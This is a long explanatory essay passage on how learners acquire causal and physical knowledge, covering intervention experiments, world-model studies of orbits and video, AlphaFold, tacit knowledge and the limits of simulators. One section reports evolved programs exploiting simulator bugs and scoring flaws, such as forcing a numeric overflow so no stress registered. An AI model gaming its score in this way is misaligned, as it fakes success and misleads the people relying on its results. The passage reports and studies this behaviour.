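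In the hospital example, such knowledge can replace a trial. If the records include blood pressure, and a reader knows from the causal graph that resistance affects who gets the drug only through blood pressure, she can compare patients with the same blood pressure. Among those who took the drug, all the patients with high blood pressure survived, as did about 1.6% of the others. High blood pressure occurs in 23.75% of all patients, so she predicts that if everyone took the drug, 0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.016, or about 25%, would survive, which is correct. If the hospital had not recorded blood pressure, or if she had the wrong graph, she could easily have recommended the drug.

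### Two valves that usually agree

A smaller example shows what an experiment adds when the reader does not know the graph. An engineer has a log of the positions of two valves, X and Y, in an unfamiliar machine. Each valve is open in half the entries, and the two are in the same position in 80% of them. Both are therefore open in 40% of entries, both are closed in 40%, and each of the two mixed combinations occurs in 10%.

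At least three mechanisms could have produced this log. X might open at random half the time and move Y, which ends up in the same position 80% of the time. Y might move X in the same way. Or a hidden motor that runs half the time might open both valves, with each valve independently matching the motor about 88.7% of the time. The valves then agree when both match the motor or neither does, which happens about 80% of the time (0.887² + 0.113² ≈ 0.8). With ten million more entries, the engineer could estimate the 80% more precisely but would still have no reason to prefer one mechanism.

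She now forces X open many times and checks Y each time. If X moves Y, Y will be open with probability 0.8. If Y normally moves X, her hand overrides that influence, and Y will still be open half the time. The same is true if a hidden motor drives both, because the motor no longer controls X. In 50 trials, she would expect to find Y open about 40 times if X moves it and about 25 times otherwise.

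If the answer is 0.5, she cannot learn from more trials with X whether Y moves X or a motor moves both. She has to force Y open and watch X.

| Mechanism | Agreement in the log | Chance that Y is open after she forces X open | Chance that X is open after she forces Y open |
|---|---|---|---|
| X moves Y | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Y moves X | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| A hidden motor moves both | 80% | 50% | 50% |

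Real machines may combine these mechanisms. If Y were open 65% of the time after she forced X open, she might conclude that X has some influence on Y and that something else accounts for the rest of the agreement. The test also requires that forcing a valve changes nothing else. Running hot water over a jar lid fails this requirement because it both expands the metal and loosens the jam.

### How many experiments does it take?

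In *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (2012, first presented in 2005), Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines worked out how many experiments it takes to find the whole causal graph of N variables. In each experiment, the researcher chooses some variables, sets their values at random, and sees which of the others respond. Observing without setting any variables also counts as an experiment.

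If there are N variables, with N greater than two, and the researcher can set only one at a time, N − 1 experiments are always enough. In the worst case she needs all of them, even if she uses each result to choose the next experiment. If she can set any number of variables at once, she needs at most log₂(N) + 1 experiments, rounded down. For 64 variables, that is 7 instead of 63. If she can set no more than eight of the 64 at once, she needs 19 experiments in the worst case.

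Setting many variables at once saves work because one experiment can test many pairs. For each pair, the researcher needs a test in which she sets one variable and leaves the other alone. If the other does not change, it might still be a cause of the one she set, or the two might be unconnected, so she also needs a test in which she sets neither or swaps their roles. With eight variables, she can set numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 in the first experiment, 1, 2, 5 and 6 in the second, 1, 3, 5 and 7 in the third, and none in the fourth, where she only observes. These four experiments include both tests for every pair.

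Watching can sometimes reveal an arrow's direction too. A torch may fail because its battery is flat or because its bulb is broken. Across all torches the two faults may be unrelated, but among torches that don't light, one with a good battery is more likely to have a broken bulb. Under the paper's assumptions, when two unrelated variables become related among cases with the same value of a third, both arrows point to the third. This pattern never appears in a graph where every pair of variables has an arrow between them, so that graph is the worst case.

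Eberhardt and colleagues make the strict assumptions that there are no hidden common causes, feedback loops or biased selection of cases, and that there is enough data to recognise every statistical relationship correctly. For systems with hidden causes, they only conjecture that N experiments on single variables, or 2 log₂(N) experiments on many at once, would suffice. The two valves fit the conjecture, since two experiments were enough to tell whether either valve moved the other.

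These counts also start from a known list of variables, but the Wrights had left Smeaton's coefficient off theirs. Prior knowledge can, however, reduce the number of experiments by ruling out some graphs from the start.

### Records of other people's experiments

Pearl argued in 2018 that a machine learning system that only optimises a property of observed data stays at the level of seeing, whatever its training objective. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), quotes this claim but argues that data received passively need not be purely observational. For example, a person or a language model that only reads a scientific paper still receives the results of someone's intervention.

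Suppose the valve log contained a maintenance note saying that a technician had forced X open 50 times and found Y open on 41 of them. Without touching the machine, the engineer could rule out both the explanation that the hidden motor acts alone and the explanation that Y moves X. The note is recorded data, but it records the result of an intervention. A language model's training text includes many such reports, from laboratory papers to accounts of people debugging software.

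A report answers the question only for the machine tested. For a machine of another design, the engineer must assume it works the same way or run her own test. Lampinen and colleagues therefore asked whether an AI system could learn how to carry out new experiments from other people's experiments.

Researchers trained a neural network to imitate an expert in a game with five variables, A to E. Each round had a new causal graph, which determined how the variables influenced one another. The expert set each variable in turn to see what changed, and then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible. During training, the network learned to predict the expert's actions but took none of its own. D never influenced E, even indirectly, in the training rounds. The researchers then let the network play on its own, using graphs in which D was the strongest influence on E.

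The network earned close to the best possible reward on these new graphs. Its choices matched the best strategy more often than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value or relying on correlations. It had learned from records how to find and use a causal link that never appeared in them.

Networks that could only watch the variables before pursuing the goal did much worse than networks that could intervene, though better than networks that had no chance to explore. Variety in training also mattered. The network generalised less well when the number of possible graph structures in training was cut from 1,277 to 428, and poorly when it was cut to 195.

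The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. In each word game, one feature (colour, shape or texture) determined which object earned a reward. The model could change one feature of an object, see whether choosing that object earned the reward, and use the results to pick an object in the final round. Its prompt contained four worked examples, in which only two of the three features ever mattered. Chinchilla could solve games in which the third feature mattered, but only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

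These results are evidence against the idea that passive training prevents a model from experimenting, but the experiments were simple. The expert in the five-variable game followed a fixed routine, so the network did not have to invent a test. In a ten-variable version, the network chose suitable tests for combinations of variables it had not seen before, but it was given a signal showing which five were relevant. Chinchilla did best when its examples always tested colour, shape and texture in the same order. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that real causal systems are often more complicated and that learning by acting can be much more effective.

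More recent systems choose their experiments more deliberately. *EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness in which an agent keeps several rival causal models, chooses the interventions on which their predictions differ most, and records those predictions before seeing the result. In simulated worlds with unfamiliar physical laws, the harness raised the first-attempt success rate from about 2% to 38% with GPT-5.4 and from 7% to 56% with GPT-5.5. The baseline used the same language models, so much of the improvement came from the harness. Tests of current models as experimenters also raise the question of whether they revise their beliefs without such help.

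### What an adaptable agent must have learned

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent which makes good decisions under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. A system that has seen enough examples could perhaps do well without understanding causes, but this result means it could do so only while conditions stay sufficiently similar.

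The valve example shows why. Suppose an agent may bet that Y is open, winning £1 if it is and losing £2 if it is not. The bet is worth taking only if Y has more than a two-thirds chance of being open. When the agent learns that someone has forced X open, it should bet if X moves Y, because the chance is then 80%, and refuse under either of the other mechanisms. An observer who knows that the agent decides well can therefore tell from its choice whether X moves Y. The observer could also recover the probabilities by varying the changes and noting exactly when the agent's decision switches.

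Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a new ward and knows that the patients there have received a certain treatment. She can't practise on them by trying random decisions, so to judge their risks well she must already know how the treatment affects diseases and how those diseases produce symptoms. The theorem covers decisions that, like the bet, do not alter the environment. It applies exactly to perfect decisions, and for slightly imperfect ones the errors in the recovered causal model grow in proportion to the agent's losses. It also requires the agent to cope with changes to every relevant variable, and few real systems have passed such a test. The proof requires only that the agent's decisions carry the same information as the causal model, which need not be stored as a diagram inside the agent.

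The result does not show how an agent could obtain this knowledge. As Richens and Everitt note, an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data do not determine. The maintenance note would give an agent a sound basis for deciding whether to bet, but the valve log alone would not, however many entries the agent read.

A related theorem concerns agents that act on their environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can achieve a wide range of goals, each with up to *n* steps, at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. They show how to extract from its choices an estimate P̂ of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. The error is at most:

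|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P is 0.5 and the agent does at least 90% as well as the best possible one, the error is at most about 0.24 for goals with up to 11 steps and 0.075 for goals with up to 101. Longer goals therefore require a more accurate world model. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not have a world model. The proof assumes that the agent can see the full state of an environment whose rules do not change, so it does not cover a machine with a hidden motor.

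### Which questions remain closed to a reader?

A reader cannot tell from records which mechanism produced the data when several fit equally well, nobody has recorded a relevant intervention, and the reader has no other knowledge that rules out all but one. The valve log without the maintenance note is an example.

A reader can still answer many other questions from recorded data. Someone may already have run the experiment, or measured the confounding variable in a system whose causal graph is known. Where scientists know the mechanisms, as in much of Newtonian physics, a reader can also calculate the effect of an action that nobody has tried. The calculation still depends on correct inputs, as the Wrights discovered when they used the published value of Smeaton's coefficient, which was wrong. The 2023 experiments also showed that a system can learn from records how to run a test whose result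 is not in them.

These theorems don't show how much a particular AI model will learn from its data. A model could read the maintenance note and fail to use it. One trained on orbits or video might predict the next movement well without learning the law behind it.

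## How much about the physical world do models learn from recorded data?

In the early 17th century Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. An astronomer with enough of a planet's past positions can draw its ellipse and predict where it will go next. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with his law of gravity, under which the sun pulls on a planet with a force proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. For an undisturbed planet the two methods give the same positions, but Newton's law can also be used to predict motion in situations nobody has seen, which an ellipse fitted to past positions cannot. For example, if the sun suddenly lost half its mass, a planet on a circular orbit would already be moving just fast enough to escape.

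Kepler's ellipses predict the sequence of a planet's positions, while Newton's law of gravitation describes the mechanism that produces it. A learner has learned the mechanism if it represents, in any form, the quantities and rules that produce the sequence and can use them to answer a different question. Pretraining directly rewards only prediction. Researchers have used orbits, board games and video to test how often models that learn to predict also learn the mechanism.

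### A model that predicted orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next position of each planet orbiting a sun. The network had 109 million parameters, and they trained it on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary motion. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

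The team then tested the network's inductive bias, which is how a learner fills gaps when its data allow more than one answer. Someone who knows Newton's mechanics and sees numbers attached to a few points on an orbit will try to explain them by masses, distances and speeds. The researchers made 100 small datasets in which the numbers were simple functions of these quantities. They briefly trained a copy of the network on each dataset and checked how it extended the pattern to other orbits. The copies often gave different numbers to planets in similar physical states, which they would not have done if the network had organised orbits by those states. They also gave similar numbers to planets in very different states.

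The network's estimates of force were also poor. The researchers trained it on forces from thousands of simulated systems, then ran a program that searches for a formula to fit its estimates. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which depends on one of the masses, *m*₁, but not on distance. The same program recovered Newton's law all five times from the estimates of a simple comparison method, which received the true masses, positions and velocities.

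Tests in smaller artificial worlds showed where the problem began. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) compares the simplest of these worlds to a frog on a row of lily pads that calls out "left", "right" or "stay" as it moves. A listener who knows where the frog started can work out which pad it is on. Vafa and colleagues trained five types of network on such calls. The networks' inductive bias matched the frog's position fairly well with two or three pads, but the match grew worse as the number of pads rose to five. With five pads, the transformer scored only 0.48 out of 1 for treating sequences alike when they ended on the same pad. Every network still predicted a legal call every time.

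The networks did worse on the board game Othello, although the moves they predicted were nearly always legal. When the researchers trained the networks to reproduce the board, they often produced one with pieces in the wrong places but the same legal moves as the real board. The networks had originally been trained to predict moves, and a partly wrong board was good enough for that.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the orbit failure to how the first team had encoded positions. That team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an unrelated starting code, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates, and added noise during training so that the network learned to recover from its own small errors. This network encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly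 and the force less well when given 100 past positions, but encoded the force almost perfectly when given only the last two.

A general-purpose network can therefore learn Newton's force from recorded orbits. But the researchers gave the network two positions because they knew that Newton's law requires only two. The network given 100 positions predicted more accurately, so training for accuracy alone would have favoured Kepler's ellipses. Detecting the force inside a network is also a weaker result than showing that the network uses it on a new task, which Vafa's test measures.

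Language models have an advantage because they have read Newton's law in textbooks. In 2025 Vafa and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the coordinates of planets in five solar systems, with ten force values for each, and asked them to fill in the rest. Most answers were poor. The researchers did not tell the models the values were forces, so the models had to recognise where the law applied. The trial was small, and all three companies have since released stronger models.

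### Video models inside and outside their training range

Video shows far more of the physical world than lists of coordinates do. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained video-generating models from scratch on simple animations of moving balls. In one task, a ball crossed the screen at constant speed. After training on 3 million videos, a model with 310 million parameters had an average speed error of 0.012 on new examples within the training range, close to the 0.010 error produced by the measuring method. For balls whose size or speed was outside that range, the error was 0.427. Training on more videos or using larger models did not reliably reduce this error.

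The models seemed to copy the nearest training example. A model trained only on fast balls moving in both directions could make a slow ball reverse for no reason. More varied training data did help with new combinations of familiar objects. When the researchers raised the number of combinations in training from 6 to 60, and the number of videos in proportion, the share of visibly wrong results fell from 67% to 10%.

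Much larger commercial models still make elementary mistakes. In *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 40 tasks and measured quantities such as falling distances and swing times in the resulting videos. The best model, ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, scored 57.76 out of 100. All eight scored above 93 on water settling to the same level in connected containers. They averaged about 27 on free fall, and none scored higher than that on a collision between equal masses. The researchers suggest that stable arrangements may be easier to reproduce than motion that must follow an exact rule.

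*PVBench* (2026) found that every video model it tested got the physics wrong for a floating block of ice with a stone inside. The water level should drop when the ice melts, because the stone displaces its own weight of water while it floats with the ice but only its own volume once it sinks. Some of the models that made the best-looking videos ranked lower on physics. The scores are approximate, however, since the automatic measurements ranked pairs of videos the same way as a human judge 52% of the time, while human judges agreed with one another 57% of the time.

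*SciWorldBench* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing what an experimenter needs, which is to predict how changing one condition changes the outcome. It had ten models generate videos of 222 pairs of experiments, where the two experiments in each pair differ in one condition and have different outcomes. For example, a whole orange floats because its peel holds air, while a peeled one sinks. A model that always showed the orange floating would be right half the time but useless for predicting the effect of peeling. The best model, Seedance 2.5, showed the right outcome in 53.8% of single videos but got both videos right in only 24.8% of pairs. Among pairs where both videos had a clear outcome, every model showed the same outcome in both videos more than half the time.

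Some of the knowledge missing from the videos appeared in text. NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Super, which handles both text and video, predicted both outcomes correctly in words for 63.1% of pairs but showed both correctly in video for only 9.0%. When the researchers added the correct outcome to its instructions, the video figure rose to 27.5%. The low video scores therefore partly reflect difficulty in depicting outcomes, and they understate how well the model can predict them in words.

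The best evidence that video models can learn a physical law comes from a study of hanging lamps in simulated earthquakes. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave six existing models further training on 5,206 videos of a lamp swinging from a shaking ceiling. Beforehand, none could produce a normal swing. Afterwards, all six reproduced resonance, the lamp's strong response to shaking near its natural rhythm. Five also reproduced the subtler fact that a pendulum takes about 7% longer to complete a 60° swing than a 10° one. By the researchers' measure, this effect accounted for less than 1% of the motion in the training videos.

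Wan2.2, the most accurate of the six, also handled new earthquakes and new objects. When the researchers halved, switched or stopped the shaking midway, its lamp responded accurately in 60 of 63 cases. Another model, HunyuanVideo-1.5, had learned the longer swing time but often failed to use it. It left the lamp hanging in the air when given a single picture of a lamp held out at 60°, but continued the motion with the correct timing when given two seconds of video of the lamp already swinging.

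These lamp videos were unusually informative because each showed the ceiling movement that caused the swing, and the shaking varied widely. Ordinary video seldom isolates a cause so clearly. The causal hierarchy theorem does not settle how much everyday physics a model can learn by watching. *World Models* (2026), a survey, still treats whether video is enough or a learner must also intervene as an open question.

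### Concepts of touch and movement

People learn what "pasta" means partly by eating it, while a model trained on text learns only from what people have written about it. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked language models to rate about 4,442 words and compared the results with ratings people had already given. The words were rated on many scales, including how pleasant a thing is, how strongly people experience it by touch, and how much they use their hands with it.

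The researchers compared models' and people's individual ratings of words, and the patterns of similarity between words. For example, people may rate pasta and roses alike for smell, but pasta is closer to noodles in look and taste, according to Hong Kong Polytechnic University's summary of the study. The models matched people best on features that do not involve the senses or the body, such as emotion, less well on sensory features, and worst on movement.

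GPT-4 and Gemini, which had learned from images as well as text, came closer to people than the text-only GPT-3.5 and PaLM, mainly on features related to vision. Images are a plausible reason, but GPT-4 and Gemini were also newer and more capable in general, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of images. All four models date from 2023 or earlier.

Ratings are also an indirect measure of physical knowledge. A model could rate jar lids exactly as people do and still fail to predict how hard to twist one. It could also give odd ratings but correctly recommend a bottle opener for removing a cap. The results fit the idea that people write a lot about how things make them feel and little about how their hands move.

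### AlphaFold and fifty years of structures

The greatest success of learning from recorded data is predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. Finding a protein's shape by experiment can take months or years. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted shapes from amino-acid sequences in a contest that checked predictions against structures experimenters had solved but not yet published. Its typical error in the position of the chain was about 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next-best entry's was 2.8. DeepMind and its partners later released predictions for more than 200 million proteins without running a new experiment for each.

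AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive founded in 1971 that by then held about 170,000 structures, each determined individually by experimenters. It also used the sequences of related proteins from many species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a harmful change in one can sometimes be offset by a change in the other, so pairs that change together across species are a clue to which parts touch. These sequences are in effect the successful results of a vast number of evolutionary trials. AlphaFold was considerably less accurate when it had fewer than about 30 related sequences.

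This store of results was sufficient for several reasons. Biologists had measured the shape of each protein in it and recorded the results in a common format. A protein's sequence contains most of the information that determines its shape, and a new protein usually resembles parts of known ones. Experimenters could also check the predictions against structures the system had not been trained on. Where all these conditions hold, a model can save people an enormous number of experiments.

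Recorded data that answers one question may not answer a slightly different one. AlphaFold's developers warn that the system may still predict a neatly folded shape for a protein with a mutation that would make it fall apart. The archive of structures it learned from consists mostly of proteins that held together well enough to measure, so it has few examples of ones that don't. Many proteins also switch between shapes as they work, but the archive often has only one of those shapes. In a 2024 study, Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions with experimental data and found that even some of the most confident ones were wrong in places. They concluded that the predictions are valuable hypotheses that speed up experiments but do not replace them.

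### What the records leave out

Most sciences have nothing like the Protein Data Bank, and their papers mainly report what worked. In 2016 chemists at Haverford College in Pennsylvania reported training a machine-learning model on attempts to grow crystals recorded in old laboratory notebooks. These included many unpublished failures, without which the model would have had little basis for telling good conditions from bad. In attempts to make new compounds, the model's recommended conditions worked 89% of the time, compared with 78% for conditions chosen by experienced chemists.

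Papers also omit conditions that nobody thought important. Two breast cancer laboratories, in California and Massachusetts, could not reproduce each other's measurements of cells from the same kind of tissue. They compared instruments and written methods without finding the cause. Eventually their scientists worked side by side and noticed that one group stirred the tissue vigorously for several hours, while the other rocked it gently for much longer. This difference changed which cells each laboratory obtained.

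Other knowledge is hard to write down even for someone who wants to. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called it tacit knowledge, and wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". His best-known example is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers into the fall, and for a given tilt, the sharpness of the turn must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Few cyclists could state this rule, and learning it would not keep a beginner upright.

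In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied how such knowledge passes between laboratories. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced a new, fairly simple design of gas laser, the TEA laser, and other groups tried to copy it. Collins interviewed scientists in Britain and North America and found that no group had built a working one from published papers alone. Every group that succeeded had been in touch with people who had already made one, usually through visits or telephone calls, and some groups failed even with that help.

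Information was missing for several reasons. Some scientists deliberately kept details from their rivals, which is secrecy rather than tacit knowledge. Others left out details that they did not know were important. For example, the laser worked only if the wire between one of its electrodes and a capacitor was short. Some early builders had a short wire because of how they had mounted the parts, and had not realised that its length mattered.

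The Canadians in Collins's study had no one to visit and got their laser working by experiment, so the study doesn't show that personal contact is the only way to learn such things. Further trials could supply what the papers lacked, but a reader with only the papers would have had to repeat some of the same work.

Many AI researchers would reply that papers are a poor sample of what people can record. A camera in each of the two cancer laboratories would have shown one group stirring and the other rocking. The *Journal of Visualized Experiments* has published films of laboratory methods since 2006, partly because scientists struggled to repeat procedures from written descriptions. Automated laboratories can log every temperature and timing, for failed experiments as well as successful ones. Sensor gloves can capture some tacit knowledge, such as the grip that loosens a jar lid.

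The reply is convincing for anything that an instrument can detect and that varies between recordings. A film of a working laser would show the short wire. But if every working laser on film had a short wire, a model could not tell from the films that the wire's length mattered, any more than the builders could. The model would need recordings of lasers that had longer wires and failed, or someone would have to build such a laser.

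## Why might games and simulators fail to teach flexible revision?

Games and simulators let a learner act, fail and try again millions of times, so they supply interventions that recorded data lack. A simulated laser can show what would happen with a longer wire, which a film of a working laser cannot, but only if the programmer gave the wire a length and wrote a rule for its effect. A learner may become very good at finding out which version of a familiar world it is in, but get no practice at discovering that the world has a feature it had never considered.

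### The closed-rules argument

The argument runs in four steps:

1. A simulator contains only the variables and rules that its authors or its training data supplied. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, give two reasons. The programmer must write down how each stimulus affects the learner's sensors, and must leave out whatever seems irrelevant, because simulating everything would take too much computing.
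2. The learner can restart the simulator at no cost, so it has little need to make each trial informative. Physical trials are different. Harris (2025), in *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science*, reports an example from Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad, a physicist at the Large Hadron Collider. If an AI learning to steer the proton beam made a mistake, the protons could melt the beam pipe.
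3. The goal usually comes with a score, so the learner does not have to decide what counts as failure. The pilot of the Wrights' 1901 glider did have to decide, when the onlookers thought his 300-foot flight was a success.
4. The learner can therefore do well by working out which known variant it faces and choosing the best response to it.

If all four hold, training rewards the learner for quickly identifying which variant of the simulator it faces, but not for inventing a new kind of explanation. The learner may then fail outside the simulator when none of those variants fits.

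### A block that sticks harder the longer it rests

Suppose a simulator contains a 1 kg block on a table. At each restart, the simulator picks a coefficient of friction, μ, between 0.1 and 0.9, and keeps that value until the next restart. The force needed to start the block moving is μ times the block's weight, which is 9.8 newtons. The learner gradually increases its push until the block moves, at about 3.9 newtons, and infers that μ is 0.4. After this one push, it knows everything about friction that can affect its score.

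Many real objects become harder to slide the longer they rest, because the contact between the two surfaces slowly strengthens. Suppose, with invented and exaggerated numbers, that a real block has a friction coefficient μ of 0.4 after one second at rest and 0.5 after 100 seconds. A push just strong enough to move the block after one second would fail after 100 seconds. No single value of μ between 0.1 and 0.9 is right for both cases.

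Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H after the learner sees data D:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

P(H) is the prior, the probability the learner gave H before seeing the data. If the prior is zero, the right-hand side is zero, however well H explains the data. The only exception is when every hypothesis on the learner's list gives the data zero probability. P(D) is then also zero, and the rule gives no answer.

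Learners usually allow for measurement error, so they seldom reach that dead end and instead settle on a wrong answer. Suppose the learner expects errors of about 0.05 and tests the block 20 times, ten times after each length of rest. If it considers only constant values of μ, it will estimate μ at about 0.45, give or take 0.01, although the block doesn't have that value after either length of rest. After 2,000 tests, its estimate would still be about 0.45, but with a margin of only 0.001.

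A typical set of 20 results is about 22,000 times more likely if μ depends on resting time than if μ is a constant 0.45. A learner that initially gave the resting-time hypothesis odds of one in a million would put the odds at about 1 in 45 after 20 tests and nearly 500 to 1 in favour after 40, but a learner that initially gave it no chance at all would still give it none.

A learner that narrows down the value of the friction coefficient μ is estimating a parameter. Allowing that friction might also depend on resting time enlarges the set of models, and Bayes' rule doesn't say how to do that. The learner could notice that its results vary more than measurement error should allow and that they fall into two groups. But it would have to check its best model against the data and have a record of how long the block had rested, and training in the simulator never rewarded it for doing the check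 or keeping the record.

Neural networks don't explicitly apply Bayes' rule, but training can push them toward behaving as if they did. In 2020, researchers at DeepMind found that networks trained across many variants of simple prediction and gambling tasks behaved almost exactly like ideal Bayesian learners for those variants.

A real pendulum shows the same kind of misfit. In *Non-Physical Intelligence Has A Ceiling*, the blogger Chaotropy used IBM researchers' films of a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from the end of another). Its motion is chaotic, so a tiny error in the starting position soon ruins a forecast. Chaotropy fitted eight coefficients in the standard equations to 16 runs and tested the result on five more. Two simulated runs whose starting points differed by the camera's error stayed close for 1.40 seconds, but the forecasts stayed close to the real pendulum for a median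 of only 0.91 seconds.

Chaotropy attributes the missing half second to effects the equations leave out, such as bending rods and joints that let the pendulum drift sideways. Fitting had already adjusted the coefficients, so recovering the half second would probably take a different model. The analysis is one person's work and assumes the camera's errors were random from frame to frame. If they were not, the true gap is smaller.

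### Thompson's chip

A physical device can contain useful effects that nobody has listed. The best-known demonstration is a 1990s experiment at the University of Sussex, described in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997). Adrian Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of a chip with 4,096 small logic cells, whose connections and functions software could change. He wanted a circuit that would distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

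An engineer would normally give such a circuit a clock or a timing component, but Thompson allowed neither. Each cell reacted within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the tones lasted 0.1 or 1 millisecond. Many people thought the task was impossible.

He used a genetic algorithm, a program that imitates breeding, to design the circuit. It began with 50 random settings of the cells, loaded each one onto the real chip and scored how differently the circuit responded to the two tones. It then made the next 50 mainly by combining the better settings and adding a few random changes. The best of the original 50 gave a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 3,500 the best circuit separated the tones almost perfectly, and the last errors disappeared around generation 4,100. The full 5,000 generations took two or three weeks.

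Thompson then held cells at a fixed output to see which ones mattered, and found that only 32 did. Some of these had no path of connections to the circuit's output, yet the circuit worked less well when he fixed them, and in one case it failed badly. He suggested that they affected their neighbours through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. In an ordinary logic simulator, cells can influence one another only along their connections, so the algorithm could not have found this circuit there.

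Paul Layzell tried to evolve oscillators, circuits that produce a steady rhythm, from ten transistors. Bird and Layzell report that some circuits earned high scores without oscillating. They used tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified radio waves from nearby computers. Other circuits did oscillate, but some stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a neighbouring bench. A simulation of one oscillator did not oscillate, even though it included all the stray capacitance the researchers expected in the hardware.

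These experiments are good evidence for the first step of the argument, that a simulator lacks whatever its designers did not think to include. They are weaker evidence about learning, because the genetic algorithm had no model of electronics to revise. It found the effects by blind trial, much as Derex's volunteers improved their wheels without understanding them.

Physical training can also be too narrow if the conditions don't vary enough. Thompson's circuit worked perfectly over the 10°C range in which it had evolved, but made errors when he warmed the chip with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cold evening. When he moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, and it took another 100 generations to restore perfect performance. He proposed evolving future circuits on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures and voltages.

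### Programs that exploited simulator errors

Simulators also contain rules their designers never intended. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected 32 cases in which evolved programs surprised the researchers running them. In the 1990s Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks. His program calculated motion in small time steps, and its errors accumulated when a body part moved very fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small parts rapidly, which gave them free energy and drove them through the water at impossible speeds. Others evolved to knock two of their own corners together, which triggered a fault in the collision rules that threw them into the air.

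In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved control programs for the cable that stops an aircraft landing on a carrier. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft or pilot.

William Punch and a group of physicists used an algorithm to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The algorithm put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their energy model to forbid this, and the algorithm found a low-energy arrangement that broke a different physical law. They gave up the collaboration.

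Sometimes the scoring was at fault, not the simulator. When Sims rewarded creatures for their average speed over the ground, he got tall, rigid ones that fell over. Falling over is physically realistic, so a more accurate simulator would have produced the same result.

A learner inside Sims's water tank cannot tell the twitching error from a law of nature. Careful tests would confirm the effect every time. The researchers recognised the errors because they already knew how real water, aircraft and atoms behave. Being good at experiments can therefore make a learner more confident of something false if it runs them all in the same faulty simulator.

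Lehman and colleagues chose these stories from 90 submissions because they were striking, so the collection does not show how common such errors are. Correcting the simulator often worked. Sims's later creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

### Can better games answer the argument?

Closed rules still leave a great deal to discover. For many programs, as Lehman and colleagues point out, nobody can predict the outcome without running them. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, found new strategies for chess and Go although its developers had built in the rules. (Harris writes that nobody taught it the rules, which is mistaken.)

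A game can also hide its rules from the player. DeepMind's later program MuZero learned chess and Go without being told the rules, by building its own model of what followed from each move. It had a vast number of games to learn from, and the rules never changed. ARC-AGI-3 is closer to the ability in question, because it puts the player in a series of unfamiliar games and gives no instructions. The rules can be entirely new to the player even though the designers know them all, because a zero prior describes only what the learner knows.

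Developers can generate such games in great variety. In the five-variable experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, the network generalised better when it had trained on more causal structures, which suggests that this variety could help. A friction simulator could let μ depend on any of 20 quantities, through any of 100 formulas. If resting time were one of the 20, the learner would encounter blocks that stick harder the longer they rest, even if no programmer knew of the effect. It might also learn that a "constant" is worth checking. But it could not learn about a quantity that the simulator did not represent, such as moisture on the underside of the block.

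A pretrained language model has hypotheses from outside the game. It has probably read that static friction can grow the longer a block rests, so it gives that explanation some probability. The closed-rules argument is therefore much stronger against a program like AlphaZero, which learned only from its game, than against a language model that practises in simulators. Practice could still do harm, because if friction stayed constant in all of a million simulated blocks, any time spent checking whether resting time mattered would have lowered the model's score, and reinforcement learning would have made such checks less likely.

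People, too, draw their hypotheses from a limited stock. Most of the students who tried BigTrak began with the same wrong idea, and the Wrights at first did not suspect Smeaton's coefficient. The limit applies to any learner that is part of the world it studies. *Embedded World-Models* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2018) notes that ideal Bayesian reasoning requires an agent to keep in mind every way its environment might be, which only an agent larger than the environment could do.

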